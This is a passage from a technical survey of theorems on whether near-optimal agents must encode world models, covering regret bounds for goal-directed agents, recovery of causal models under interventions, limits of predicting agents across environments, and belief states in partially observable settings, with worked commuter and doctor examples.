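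In a large environment, an agent can even have low average regret without knowing anything. Suppose there are 20 states, as in Richens and colleagues' simulations. The probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. An agent that always bets "at most k", as if no outcome ever happened, is wrong for only about 5% of the values of k on average. Its average regret is therefore at most about 0.05, which easily meets a requirement of 0.1. The observer recovers a model in which every transition has probability zero. The model's average error is only 0.05, so the theorem holds, but the model is useless. Low average regret is informative only if it is well below one divided by the number of states.

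### Agents that choose at random

Cifuentes keeps the worst-case guarantee but lets the agent randomise, as policies from many current training methods do. Randomising could conceivably replace knowledge. Cifuentes compares two tests for whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test uses random trials and fairly simple facts about arithmetic, while the deterministic AKS algorithm needs deeper theory.

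The observer now looks at which bet the agent is more likely to take. If she takes the worse bet at least half the time, her chance of success is at most 1/2. That is acceptable only if (1 − δ) times the better bet's probability is also at most 1/2. So she must favour the better bet whenever its probability is above

1/(2(1 − δ)),

which is 0.556 when δ is 0.1. The observer finds the largest k for which she is at least as likely to choose "more than k" as "at most k", and divides it by n. Cifuentes then uses Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter than Chebyshev's far from the mean, to show that

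|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, this is 0.12. It rises to only 0.27 when δ is 0.49, but when δ reaches 0.5, L becomes infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

The limit arises because the commuter can choose at random. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k", she succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever P is. The best policy succeeds with probability at most 1, so her failure rate is at most 1/2, even though her choices contain no information about the bus. A deterministic agent must take one bet or the other, which is why even a failure rate of 0.9 revealed something about P in the original theorem.

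Cifuentes attributes the limit to the proof's use of two-way choices, but a more elaborate coin-tosser shows that other goals can't remove it. Imagine two cities that differ only in their buses, which are almost always on time in one and almost always late in the other. The commuter has a perfect rulebook for each city. Whenever she receives a goal, she tosses a coin to decide which rulebook to follow until she has finished. In either city she picks the right rulebook half the time, so she achieves every goal, of any depth, with at least half the best possible probability. But her policy is the same in both cities, so nobody can infer from it how reliable the buses are.

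The average-case theorem has no explicit limit on δ̄, but its bound can still be uninformative. Someone who tosses a coin for every bet has an average regret close to 1/2 when n is large, and the bound is then about 1/2 or more, which is no better than guessing that P is 0.5.

### Goals with only two alternatives

The goals so far are simple to state in English but very long when written out. A sequential goal specifies the result of every try in order, so "at most k times out of 25 or more than k times" has to list all 2²⁵ possible sequences of results, which is more than 33 million.

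Cifuentes shows that goals with two alternatives are enough for a deterministic agent. The observer asks the commuter to choose between being on time r times in a row, which has probability Pʳ, and being late n times in a row, which has probability (1 − P)ⁿ. The observer varies r to find where the commuter's choice switches, which determines the ratio of ln(1 − P) to ln P to within 1/n.

Suppose the bus is on time with probability 0.3 and n is 50. Being late 50 times in a row has a probability of about 1 in 56 million. Being on time 14 times in a row is more likely, at 1 in 21 million, but being on time 15 times in a row is less likely, at 1 in 70 million. A perfect agent therefore switches between 14 and 15, so the observer can infer that P is between 0.292 and 0.302.

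A failure rate of 0.1 barely moves the commuter's switching point. It lets the commuter take a bet 10% less likely than the alternative, but each extra on-time arrival cuts the probability by 70%. In general, the error for an agent with δ below 1/2 is of order (log n)/n, which shrinks faster than 1/√n.

Richens and colleagues used much the same goals in their simulations, where they had only a weaker guarantee. Cifuentes's stronger guarantee gives a better bound only when n is large. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 0.25 at n = 50, which is worse than the 2025 bound and remains worse until n is in the thousands.

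The assumption is also stronger than it sounds. It covers far fewer goals, but it requires the agent to choose well between two outcomes that are both almost impossible. Checking this by watching the agent succeed or fail would take hundreds of millions of attempts at a single goal.

### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues showed that an agent's small failures can accumulate on deeper goals until no fixed δ holds. This can happen wherever the imperfection is. If the commuter is slightly bad at catching a tram she never otherwise needs, a goal that requires the tram often enough will break her guarantee for the whole city, including the bus she understands perfectly.

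They therefore assess each transition separately, using goals whose best achievable probability depends only on that transition. For each r from 0 to n − 1, the observer asks the commuter to choose between being on time exactly r times out of n and being on time exactly r + 1 times. The ratio of the second probability to the first is

(n − r)/(r + 1) × P/(1 − P),

which equals 1 when P = (r + 1)/(n + 1). Each question therefore compares P with one mark on a scale whose marks are 1/(n + 1) apart. A perfect agent's switch places P between two neighbouring marks, and the midpoint is off by at most 1/(2(n + 1)).

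If her failure rate on these goals is at most δ, for δ below 1/2, she can switch only where the ratio is between 1 − δ and 1/(1 − δ). Lu and colleagues show that the error is then at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

The first part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the second is roughly proportional to δ and doesn't shrink. For P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the total is 0.04.

### Knowing the answer in advance

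The procedure that issues the certificates takes the true transition probability as an input. It works out which values of P would make the agent's choices acceptable, and certifies the transition if the true value is among them. It returns an estimate of P only after this step. For transitions with probability 0 or 1, a separate version checks the agent's choices and then returns the true probability as the estimate.

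This is circular as a way of discovering the environment, but Lu and colleagues reply that they aim instead to find where an agent's implied model is accurate. They suggest getting the true probability from a simulator, logged data or targeted experiments. They add that only the certification needs the true probability, since anyone who already knew the agent was competent on these goals could compute the estimate from its choices alone.

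This is a reasonable defence of the procedure as an audit. It also points to a difficulty that all these theorems share, which is that nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing the transition probabilities, because they determine what the best policy would achieve. Lu and colleagues try to check the value of δ that the other papers assume.

But the input does weaken their experimental evidence. They trained 10 agents in a random world with 20 states and found much smaller errors on certified transitions than on the rest. For an agent that switches once, the estimate always lies in the range that the agent's choices allow. If the true probability also lies in that range, the two must be close. The certificates therefore select accurate estimates by construction, and the smaller errors do not independently confirm that the method works.

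With δ = 0.1 and n = 50, only 34% of the tested transitions passed. With δ = 0.01 and n = 100, the average error on certified transitions was about 0.003, but only 7% passed.

A certificate also covers less than the definition of competence requires, because the procedure looks only at the agent's first action. The commuter could make every bet correctly and then get lost on the way to the bus stop. In a demonstration using a 625-state maze, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops when sent to the pen and paper. This suggests that the certificates track practical ability, though one maze with hand-placed objects is a small test.

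### Comparing the bounds

The next table gives the bounds for P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, with γ = 0.25 for the average-case theorem. The second column shows each formula as published with n = 50, and the third shows the bounds when every agent has 50 tries. The fourth, which is not in the papers, shows the largest error such an agent could cause, calculated from the binomial probabilities.

| Result | Bound at n = 50 | Bound with 50 tries | Largest possible error with 50 tries | Bound as n grows |
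|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, deterministic agent | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Cifuentes, randomised agent | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Lu and colleagues, certified transition | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| *What Capable Agents Must Know*, average over transitions | 0.40, plus the O(1/n) term | 0.40, plus the O(1/n) term | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With the same number of tries, the 2025 bound is clearly better than the one for randomised agents. The two look about equally good only because n counts sub-goals in the 2025 bound. Lu and colleagues' bound, which they present as the tightest, is the tightest for short tasks, but the fourth column suggests that this is mostly because their proof is more careful. An agent that meets any of the three worst-case conditions here reveals P to within 0.02. Only the average-case condition allows a much larger error, and even its bound is more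 than twice the largest error that can occur.

### Why some errors never shrink

Suppose the commuter believes that the bus is on time with probability 0.52, when the true figure is 0.5, and always takes the bet that her belief favours. Her regret depends on which goals the observer sets:

| Goals | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At most k" or "more than k", failure rate on the worst goal | 0% | 38% | over 99.9% |
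| The same goals, average regret | 0% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| "Exactly r" or "exactly r + 1", failure rate on the worst goal | 0% | 6% | 7.7% |
| On time r times in a row or late n times in a row, failure rate on the worst goal | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With 10,000 tries, the number of on-time arrivals is almost certain to be within 200 of 5,000. The commuter expects about 5,200, so when k is 5,199 she bets on "more than k" and is almost sure to lose. If her failure rate must stay below 0.1 on every goal of this kind, she can't have this belief. More tries rule out smaller errors, which is why the bounds of Cifuentes and of Richens and colleagues shrink to zero as the number of tries grows.

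Those disasters barely raise her average regret, however. She bets wrongly only when k/n is between about 0.50 and 0.52, which is 2% of the values of k, so her average regret never rises much above 0.02 however large n is. In general, an error in a belief about a transition produces an average regret of about the same size on that transition. An observer who knows only that the average regret is at most 0.1 can therefore never rule out an average error of about 0.1. By choosing a γ closer to 1/2 as n grows, we can lower the theorem's floor from 0.15 to almost 0.1, but no further.

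The "exactly r" goals leave a floor for a different reason. Neighbouring counts always have similar probabilities near the point where she switches, so a slightly wrong belief leads her only to a slightly worse bet. Her belief of 0.52 lowers her chance of success on any of these goals by less than 8%, however many tries there are.

In the commuter example, if P is strictly between 0 and 1, any fixed error in her belief, however small, drives her failure rate on some "at most k" goal towards 100% as n grows. So to assume that her failure rate stays below a fixed level for every n is already to assume that her choices match the true probability exactly, and a bound that shrinks to zero is not simply a better result, because it relies on that assumption.

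## Agents that stay nearly optimal when the environment changes

The theorems about goals assume that the environment's probabilities never change. But a doctor may move to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment, and still have to make good decisions on the first day. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent's regret stays below a small δ across a large enough set of such changes, its choices determine an approximate model of what causes what in its environment. Regret here is the absolute shortfall in expected utility, not a failure rate, and the utilities of the best and worst possible outcomes differ by 1.

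### Causes and interventions

A causal Bayesian network has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of its direct causes' values. An intervention changes how one variable gets its value without changing how the others get theirs. Hosing a pavement makes it wet without making rain more likely, whereas seeing a wet pavement is evidence of rain. We can tell which way the arrow between rain and wet pavement points from the effects of interventions, but not from the probabilities of the two occurring together.

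In Richens and Everitt's theorem, the agent makes a single decision. It must stay nearly optimal under interventions on every variable that affects its utility, including variables it never sees, and under random mixtures of those interventions. Each intervention either fixes a variable at some value or transforms it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as swapping "present" and "absent". The observer knows the utility function, tells the agent which intervention has happened, and sees only the agent's decisions.

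### Mixing interventions until the choice flips

Richens and Everitt work through a case with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. In their medical version, a doctor decides whether to give a ward's patients a painkiller. The hidden variables are two diseases, X and Y, which she can treat but not detect. The next table shows the painkiller's net benefit, with numbers chosen for illustration. Withholding it is worth 0.

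| | Y absent | Y present |
|---|---|---|
| X absent | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| X present | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Suppose the observer wants to know p, the chance that a patient has Y after a treatment has removed X. On a ward of such patients, the painkiller is worth 0.4p − 0.2(1 − p) on average, or 0.6p − 0.2. If p is 0.2, the painkiller's average value is −0.08, so the doctor withholds it. From her choice, the observer can infer only that p is at most 1/3.

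To get an exact number, the observer describes a mixed ward. Each patient has had X removed with probability q, and otherwise definitely has Y and not X, so that the painkiller is worth 0.4. When q is 0 the doctor should give the painkiller, and when q is 1 she should withhold it. In between, the two choices are equally good when

q(0.6p − 0.2) + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.

A perfect doctor switches at q = 5/6, which gives p = 0.2. The patients with a known benefit serve the same purpose as Savage's lottery tickets.

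The observer then repeats the procedure for wards where every patient has X. If the chance of Y there is 0.6, X must be a cause of Y, because changing X changed Y. In larger networks, the observer starts with the variables that affect utility directly, finds their causes, then the causes of those, and so on. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must take account of whatever influences the outcome, and whatever influences those influences.

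### What regret hides

A doctor with regret of up to δ may switch a little early or late. Richens and Everitt show that the resulting errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, but the factor of proportionality depends on the environment and can be large.

Suppose the doctor happens to switch at exactly the right points, but the observer knows only that her regret is at most δ. The observer can then determine the chance of Y to within 2δ for patients without X, but only to within 23δ for patients with X. The painkiller helps patients with X almost as much whether or not they have Y, so even a large error about Y would add little to the doctor's regret.

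| Regret at most | Chance of Y without X (truly 0.2) | Chance of Y with X (truly 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.19 to 0.21 | 0.485 to 0.715 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 0.14 to 1 |

With a regret of 0.02, the two ranges overlap, so the observer can't tell whether X affects Y. Richens and Everitt's method includes an arrow only when the ranges don't overlap, so it never adds a false arrow but can miss real ones. Richens and Everitt describe the missed links as weak, with effects of order δ. In this example, though, X triples the chance of Y, and the method still misses the link at a regret of 2% of the utility scale, because the link matters very little to the agent's decision.

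The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, meaning that if we drew an environment's probabilities and utilities at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. One exception is an environment in which some variable changes how widely an outcome varies but not its average. The agent maximises an average, so its choices never depend on that variable.

Exact exceptions to the theorem are rare, but environments that are nearly exceptions are not. If the painkiller were worth exactly 0.6 to every patient with X, we could not infer from the doctor's choices how many of those patients had Y. If it were worth 0.6 to those without Y and 0.61 to those with Y, the theorem would apply, but the margin of error would be about 400δ.

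### From a model back to good decisions

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse. If every probability in a causal model is within a small ε of the truth, an agent that plans with the model has regret that grows in proportion to ε, whichever of these interventions occurs. Suppose the doctor puts the chance of Y without X at 0.35 instead of 0.2. She will estimate the painkiller's average benefit at 0.01 and give it, which leaves her patients worse off by 0.08 on average. Her error of 0.15 about Y can't change the estimated benefit by more than 0.09, so the regret it causes on this ward can't exceed 0.09.

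They tested the recovery method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, one of which always caused the other, and plotted the errors against the agent's permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any intervention, the method still found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average error in the probabilities also seemed to grow less than proportionally with regret.

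The observer could estimate the switching point more accurately from these agents than in the theorem's worst case. Richens and Everitt calculated the best decision for each environment and had the agent choose at random whenever both decisions were within the permitted regret. The observer estimates the switching point by trying many random values of q and counting how often the agent makes each decision. The agent's mistakes fall about equally on both sides of the right switching point, so they largely cancel in the count. An agent that always switched late could have the same regret but cause a much larger error in the observer's estimate.

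### When the agent's choice affects the environment

The 2024 proof requires that the agent's decision not affect any other variable that matters to its utility. The doctor's painkiller, for example, can relieve symptoms but can't make either disease more likely. This requirement suits prediction and classification but excludes most control tasks. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which changes the traffic it drives through.

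Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents whose actions affect their environment, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that it does in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their algorithm recovers a causal model from such an agent, and they apply it to tasks with several steps and several agents. Under certain conditions, one adaptable agent's choices are enough to recover the full model and work out optimal policies for the others. The algorithm queries optimal policies, so it extends the exact theorem but doesn't by itself provide an error bound for agents that are only nearly optimal.

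### When nobody announces the change

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent is told exactly how its environment has changed, although real agents rarely are. They argue that this information only makes the task easier, since an agent can always ignore it. The knowledge an agent needs to cope with announced changes is therefore also necessary when the changes are unannounced.

That is right for an agent that has to choose well immediately, the case they have in mind. But the proof uses only the policy that the agent ends up with in each environment, however it got there. A doctor could arrive on every ward knowing nothing and try the painkiller on a few patients until she sees whether it helps. Her final choices across all the wards would encode the same causal model, but she couldn't predict what would work on the next ward. To conclude that an agent had the causal knowledge beforehand,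 an observer needs to know that it adapted without practising in the new environment.

In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) describe an agent that must infer how its environment has changed. It assigns a probability to every combination of hidden state and possible change, and updates these probabilities as it makes observations. They prove that the best achievable value keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods rely on. They show how an agent could cope with an unannounced change, but not that every agent that copes must have such beliefs.

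### New goals and new environments

An agent that can pursue many goals in a fixed environment needs less causal knowledge than one that can cope with changes. In their 2025 paper on general agents, Richens and colleagues explain the difference with an environment whose state has two variables, one of which affects the other. To achieve goals there, an agent needs to know the probability of each pair of values after each action, but not which variable affects the other.

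For example, suppose that on 40% of mornings the commuter's bus stop is crowded and her bus is late, on 40% neither happens, on 10% the stop is crowded but the bus is on time, and on 10% the bus is late but the stop isn't crowded. Crowds might delay the bus because boarding takes longer, or they might build up because the bus is late. The commuter can pursue any goal involving crowds and delays without knowing which explanation is true.

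Then the bus company opens a second stop, which gets rid of the crowds. If crowds caused the delays, the bus will now be late 20% of the time. If the delays caused the crowds, it will still be late half the time. If walking gets her to work on time 70% of the time, she should walk in the second case but take the bus in the first. She can't work out which case she is in from what she needed to know for her old goals.

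Richens and Everitt point out that an agent's optimal choices for a single utility function, under all the interventions, determine the causal model. Anyone can then use the model to find the best policy for a different utility function over the same variables. The choices of an agent that performs well in changed environments therefore contain the information needed for new goals, though the agent may not be able to use it that way.

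*What Capable Agents Must Know* says its average-regret theorem establishes the same level of causal knowledge as Richens and Everitt's theorem, but with a much weaker assumption about regret. Both theorems concern the effects of interventions, but the average-regret theorem covers only the agent's own actions. The commuter could know the effects of her own actions and still not know what effect a second bus stop will have.

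### Predicting an agent from one environment

Someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system often has records of its behaviour in one environment and wants to know what it will do in another. They seldom have records of how it handles every possible intervention. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much can be predicted about the system's behaviour in a new environment from records of just one. They assume that the system acts as if guided by a causal model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment, which they call grounding.

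In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects recovery. The patients are of five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart in advance:

| Type | Healthy blood pressure | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

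Now suppose a hospital uses the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Types 1 and 4 already had it, so nothing changes for them. The records don't show how the other 60% will respond. Under one causal model that fits the records, treatment 1 will now cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 only 20%. Under another, treatment 1 will cure 40% and treatment 0 80%. Systems with these two models would have behaved identically in training but would now choose different treatments.

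The records do limit what the cure rates can be. Treatment 1 must cure at least the 40% of patients in types 1 and 4, and might cure everyone. Treatment 0 must cure type 4 and fail to cure type 1, so it cures between 20% and 80% of patients. The system may therefore assign treatment 1's advantage any value from −0.4 to 0.8.

Bellot and Richens's theorem with Everitt turns this reasoning into a general test. In its simplest form, an observer can rule out decision B if and only if some other decision A satisfies

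a > b + u.

Here a is the fraction of training cases under A that already had the new value of the changed variable and turned out well, b is the same fraction under B, and u is the fraction of cases under B that lacked the new value. The observer can't rule out treatment 0, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. Prediction therefore works best when the change gives every case a value that was already common in training. Records from more than one environment narrow the range further. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, the observer can't rule out any decision.

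Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions of perfect grounding and perfect optimisation. If the system's beliefs about each treatment may be wrong by up to 0.1 on any event, they estimate that treatment 1's believed advantage lies between −0.55 and 0.88. Their estimate uses random sampling, which misses the extremes, and a direct calculation gives −0.6 and 0.9. If the system reliably acts only on differences in utility greater than λ, the test becomes a > b + u + λ. Both imperfections weaken the prediction gradually. In this example they matter much less than the missing information, because the range was already 1.2 wide with perfect grounding and perfect optimisation.

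Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, however common the new conditions were in training. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if it would have led to the same utility had they belonged to a different group. We can observe how members of each group fared, but not how the same person would have fared in a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, whatever the agent does, it could believe its decisions are perfectly fair or believe they are far from fair.

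The cure rates limit what the system can believe about harm but don't fully determine it. Here, a treatment harms a patient if they don't recover with it but would have recovered with the alternative. The limits that Bellot and colleagues print can't be right for this definition, because they imply that a treatment harms everyone when both treatments always work. Under the standard limits, if the treatment cures a fraction s of patients and the alternative cures t, the harmed fraction is at least t − s (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of t and 1 − s. In training, treatment 1 cures 60% and treatment 0 cures 40%, so the system may believe that choosing treatment 1 harms anywhere from none of its patients to 40% of them.

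Watching the system under every possible intervention wouldn't generally close these gaps. Interventions reveal what fraction of patients each treatment cures, but not whether the two treatments cure the same patients.

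## Agents that cannot see the whole state

In the theorems about goals, the agent saw the full state of its environment at every step. When part of the state is hidden, two moments that look the same may require different actions, and the agent can tell them apart only by what it saw earlier. The theorems only partly support the intuition that an agent that handles this well must track how likely each hidden state is.

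### Enough to act on, but not required

Suppose the commuter is in her windowless basement and must decide, before she leaves, whether to carry her umbrella home. Given the utilities in the table of walks, she should carry it if the chance of rain is above 0.4. It rains with probability 0.6 after a rainy day and 0.2 after a dry one. She sees the weather once she is outside, but until then her only clue is a colleague's coat, which is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones.

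If yesterday was dry, the odds of rain start at 1:4. A wet coat is nine times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one, so it raises the odds to 9:4, a probability of 0.69. The same calculation gives the other chances of rain:

| | Coat wet | Coat dry |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday rainy | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Yesterday dry | 0.69 | 0.03 |

A belief state is a summary of an agent's past observations that is sufficient to predict future ones. The standard choice is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done. An agent that chooses its actions from its belief state alone can do as well as one that uses its complete history. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) traces this classical result to Karl Åström's work in 1965.

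Two properties make this true. The belief state determines the average reward of each action, and it determines how likely each possible next belief state is. An agent can therefore plan as if the belief state were an ordinary, visible state. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, call any summary with both properties an information state, and the classical result holds for all of them. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is one with hidden states.)

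The result shows that a belief state is enough for acting optimally, but an optimal agent may not need one. The commuter can make the best decision every day by carrying her umbrella whenever the coat is wet, without remembering yesterday or estimating any probability. An agent could also base its choices on a complete record of its observations. Some problems have information states simpler than the full set of probabilities. When the environment is linear and the noise is Gaussian, for example, the agent needs only its best estimate of the state.

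Sinha and Mahajan also describe a row of cells in which one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The correct action depends on the cell, and many cells look alike. Since nothing happens by chance, the agent can earn the maximum reward by following a fixed list of actions without using its observations. But this agent does track the state in a sense, because its place in the list matches the number of its cell.

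### Bets on future observations

Richens and colleagues left open what competence implies when the state is hidden. *What Capable Agents Must Know* addresses this question using bets about what the agent will observe. The observer chooses a "test", which is a fixed sequence of actions and a set of results that count as success. One test might be "go to the office for the next three days and see at least two wet coats". The commuter signals whether she is betting for or against success, then carries out the actions.

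Let p be the probability of success given the agent's history. The best bet wins with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Her regret is measured against that probability, so she incurs no regret for not knowing what her observations don't reveal.

The betting lemma from the average-case theorem applies here without change. Call a bet lopsided if its better side wins with probability at least 1/2 + γ. Averaged over histories and tests, the probability that a bet is lopsided and the agent takes the wrong side is at most

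δ̄/c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ)

and δ̄ is the average regret. With γ = 0.25 and δ̄ = 0.02, this is 0.03. If half of the bets are lopsided, the agent gets at most 6% of those wrong.

Nayebi says this forces the agent to have a predictive world model, provided that some lopsided bets favour success and others favour failure. That condition rules out an agent that always gives the same answer, but not one that gives a fixed answer to each test. Suppose the chance of rain were 0.2 every day, whatever the commuter had seen. She would have no regret if she always bet against "it will rain" and for "it will stay dry". Her answers would reflect a fact about the climate, but she wouldn't be tracking anything.

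Even perfect bets may reveal very little about the probabilities. Suppose a light in the basement will come on tomorrow, either green or red, and stay that colour forever. The chance of green is r, which is above 1/2. Only two sequences of observations are possible, all green and all red. Whether r is 0.51 or 0.99, the commuter does best by betting for any test that counts all green as a success and against any other test. An observer therefore can't tell which value r has from any set of even-money bets. Nayebi uses an environment like this to prove that the probabilities can't, in general, be recovered from such bets.

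The light comes on only once, so repeated tries can't provide a scale, as they did when the agent could see the full state.

### Adding lotteries

Nayebi, like Savage, uses lotteries to restore the scale. The observer asks the commuter to choose between a test and each of K lotteries, whose known chances of winning are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The estimate of p is the fraction of lotteries she turns down in favor of the test. If she decides at random, the estimate is instead the average of her probabilities of choosing the test.

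With K = 10, the lotteries have chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If p is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers the test to the three lotteries with the lowest chances, so the estimate is 3/10.

Now suppose the agent is imperfect and switches at p + e instead of p. It then wrongly chooses the test over a fraction e of the lotteries. Each of these was better than the test by somewhere between 0 and e, or e/2 on average, so these mistakes lower its overall chance of winning by about e²/2. The squared error is therefore at most about twice the regret. Allowing for the gaps between lotteries, the theorem states that

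average (p̂ − p)² ≤ 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²),

where p̂ is the estimate and δ̄ is now the average regret on the lottery bets.

For δ̄ = 0.01 and K = 10, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.0025 = 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. Adding more lotteries barely lowers this, since the first term alone allows an error of 0.14. Cutting the regret to 0.001 with the same ten lotteries lowers the error to 0.067. With a single even-money lottery, the bound is 1/4 even for a perfect agent, which allows an error of 0.5.

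Small errors in belief are harder to detect here than in the average-case theorem for visible states, where an error produces an average regret of about the same size. With lotteries, an error of 0.1 may produce a regret of only about 0.005 to 0.01.

The guarantee also holds only on average over histories and tests. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the commuter could be as accurate as the lotteries allow on 94% of the questions and off by 0.5 on the other 6%.

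Each estimate covers one test after one history, so the observer learns what the agent predicts but not how it would revise its predictions. Nayebi proves that the revision rule is also recoverable if a short list of core tests determines all the others through linear equations. The agent's average regret must also be very low. One small example has two core tests, two actions and two observations, with core probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after one history and 0.2 and 0.8 after another. In this example, the theorem's conditions hold only if the average regret is below about 0.002.

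### What the agent can't afford to forget

These bets also limit what an agent can forget. Suppose it rained yesterday, and in the afternoon a colleague who never wears a coat comes into the basement. The commuter learns nothing about the rain from this visit, and her latest observation is the same whether the coat she saw in the morning was wet or dry. But the chance of rain is 0.93 if that coat was wet and 0.14 if it was dry.

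Suppose she has forgotten the morning. She must then bet on rain with the same probability in both cases:

- If she always bets on rain, she does well after the wet coat. After the dry coat she wins 14% of the time instead of 86%, a regret of 0.83. Her average over the two cases is 0.42.
- If she always bets against rain, she wins 7% of the time instead of 93% after the wet coat, a regret of 0.93. Her average is 0.46.
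- If she chooses at random, her average is somewhere between these two figures.

So if the two cases come up equally often, forgetting the coat costs her an average regret of at least 0.42. The general theorem considers pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Let s be how often, for a random pair and a random test, the agent's memory is the same after both histories although they call for opposite bets, each lopsided by at least γ. Then its average regret is at least

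s × c(γ)/2.

In the commuter's case γ is 0.36, which gives the 0.42. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 could confuse pairs as different as these at most 2.4% of the time.

This result comes closer than the others to showing that an agent needs a belief state, but it has a gap. Even-money bets penalise the agent only for merging histories that call for opposite bets. After seeing a wet coat, the commuter should bet on rain whether its chance is 0.93 or 0.69, so forgetting yesterday's weather, which determines the chance, doesn't make the bet any worse.

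Offering lotteries as alternatives would close the gap. If the alternative to betting on rain is a lottery that wins with probability 0.8, she should bet on rain when the chance of rain is 0.93 and take the lottery when the chance of rain is 0.69. By the same reasoning as before, forgetting yesterday now gives her an average regret of at least 0.067 on this question. With enough different lotteries, an agent has some regret whenever it merges two histories that give a test different probabilities, though the regret shrinks as the probabilities get closer. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem used a varied set of later problems for the same purpose.

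The theorem concerns which histories the agent can tell apart, not how it must store the difference. A full record of the agent's observations would satisfy it. To get a stronger result, Nayebi assumes that memory keeps only the distinctions that the lopsided bets require. If two such agents' regret goes to zero, their memories must match, apart from the labels each uses. This result depends mostly on the assumption that memory is minimal, since an agent can have low regret without discarding harmless details.

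*What Capable Agents Must Know* draws broader conclusions from the same theorem. It argues that competence favours modular memory when tests come in separate blocks, and persistent internal variables that resemble emotions when the agent faces shifting conditions. The mathematics establishes only that the agent must remember the distinctions each block or condition requires. A single memory with no modules would satisfy the theorems equally well if it preserved all of those distinctions.

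### Modelling states that the agent never sees

Cifuentes proves what seems to be a much stronger result. The theorem for randomised agents, that the true transition probabilities can be recovered with the same error bound whenever δ is below 1/2, still holds when the state is hidden, even if every state looks the same.

Suppose the commuter lives in permanent fog and can never tell where she is. The observer gives her the usual goal, in which she raises or taps her umbrella to bet on how many times in 25 tries the eight o'clock bus will get her to work on time.

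After her opening signal, she can choose every action at random. The city is finite and she can reach every part of it from every other part, so she will eventually have taken that bus 25 times, although she won't know it. Each time, she gets to work on time with probability P, the same as if she could see. No policy can do better, because nothing she does affects P. The best achievable probabilities and the rest of the proof are therefore the same as without the fog. To be nearly optimal, she must usually make the better opening bet, and which bet is better depends on P.

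Cifuentes acknowledges that the result is counterintuitive and gives several reasons for it. The goals refer to hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without learning that it has. The goals also require no navigation skill, since moving at random is optimal, though only because there is no deadline. If taking longer counted against the agent, the theorem might fail.

The commuter would also have difficulty acquiring such competence on her own. In the fog, nothing she observes depends on P, so she can't learn P from her own observations. Someone who could see the buses would have to tell her, or reward her for good bets. Such help is plausible for artificial agents. Sinha and Mahajan mention training methods in which one part of the learning system has access to the simulator's hidden state, while the part that chooses actions does not.

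The result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. In the fog, every place gives the same observation, so whether the commuter achieves such a goal depends only on her own actions, and the best policy is the same for every value of P. A milder version of the problem arises whenever hidden states differ in ways that never affect observations. Suppose a rainy day is either drizzle or downpour, which look identical to the commuter and are equally likely to be followed by a dry day. The chance that drizzle turns into a downpour then doesn't affect her observations, so her success at predicting them can't reveal that chance. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer can recover from goals of this kind.

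Nayebi's bets therefore reveal what an agent expects to observe after a particular history, whereas the goals Cifuentes uses reveal fixed facts about how hidden states change. The commuter in the fog encodes an accurate world model but has no use for a belief state, because she ignores everything that happens after her opening signal.

### How much an imperfect summary can cost

Subramanian and colleagues start from a summary of the history and bound how much an agent loses by planning as if the summary were exact. The bound applies to what they call an approximate information state, which is a summary that has the two properties of an information state to within a small error.

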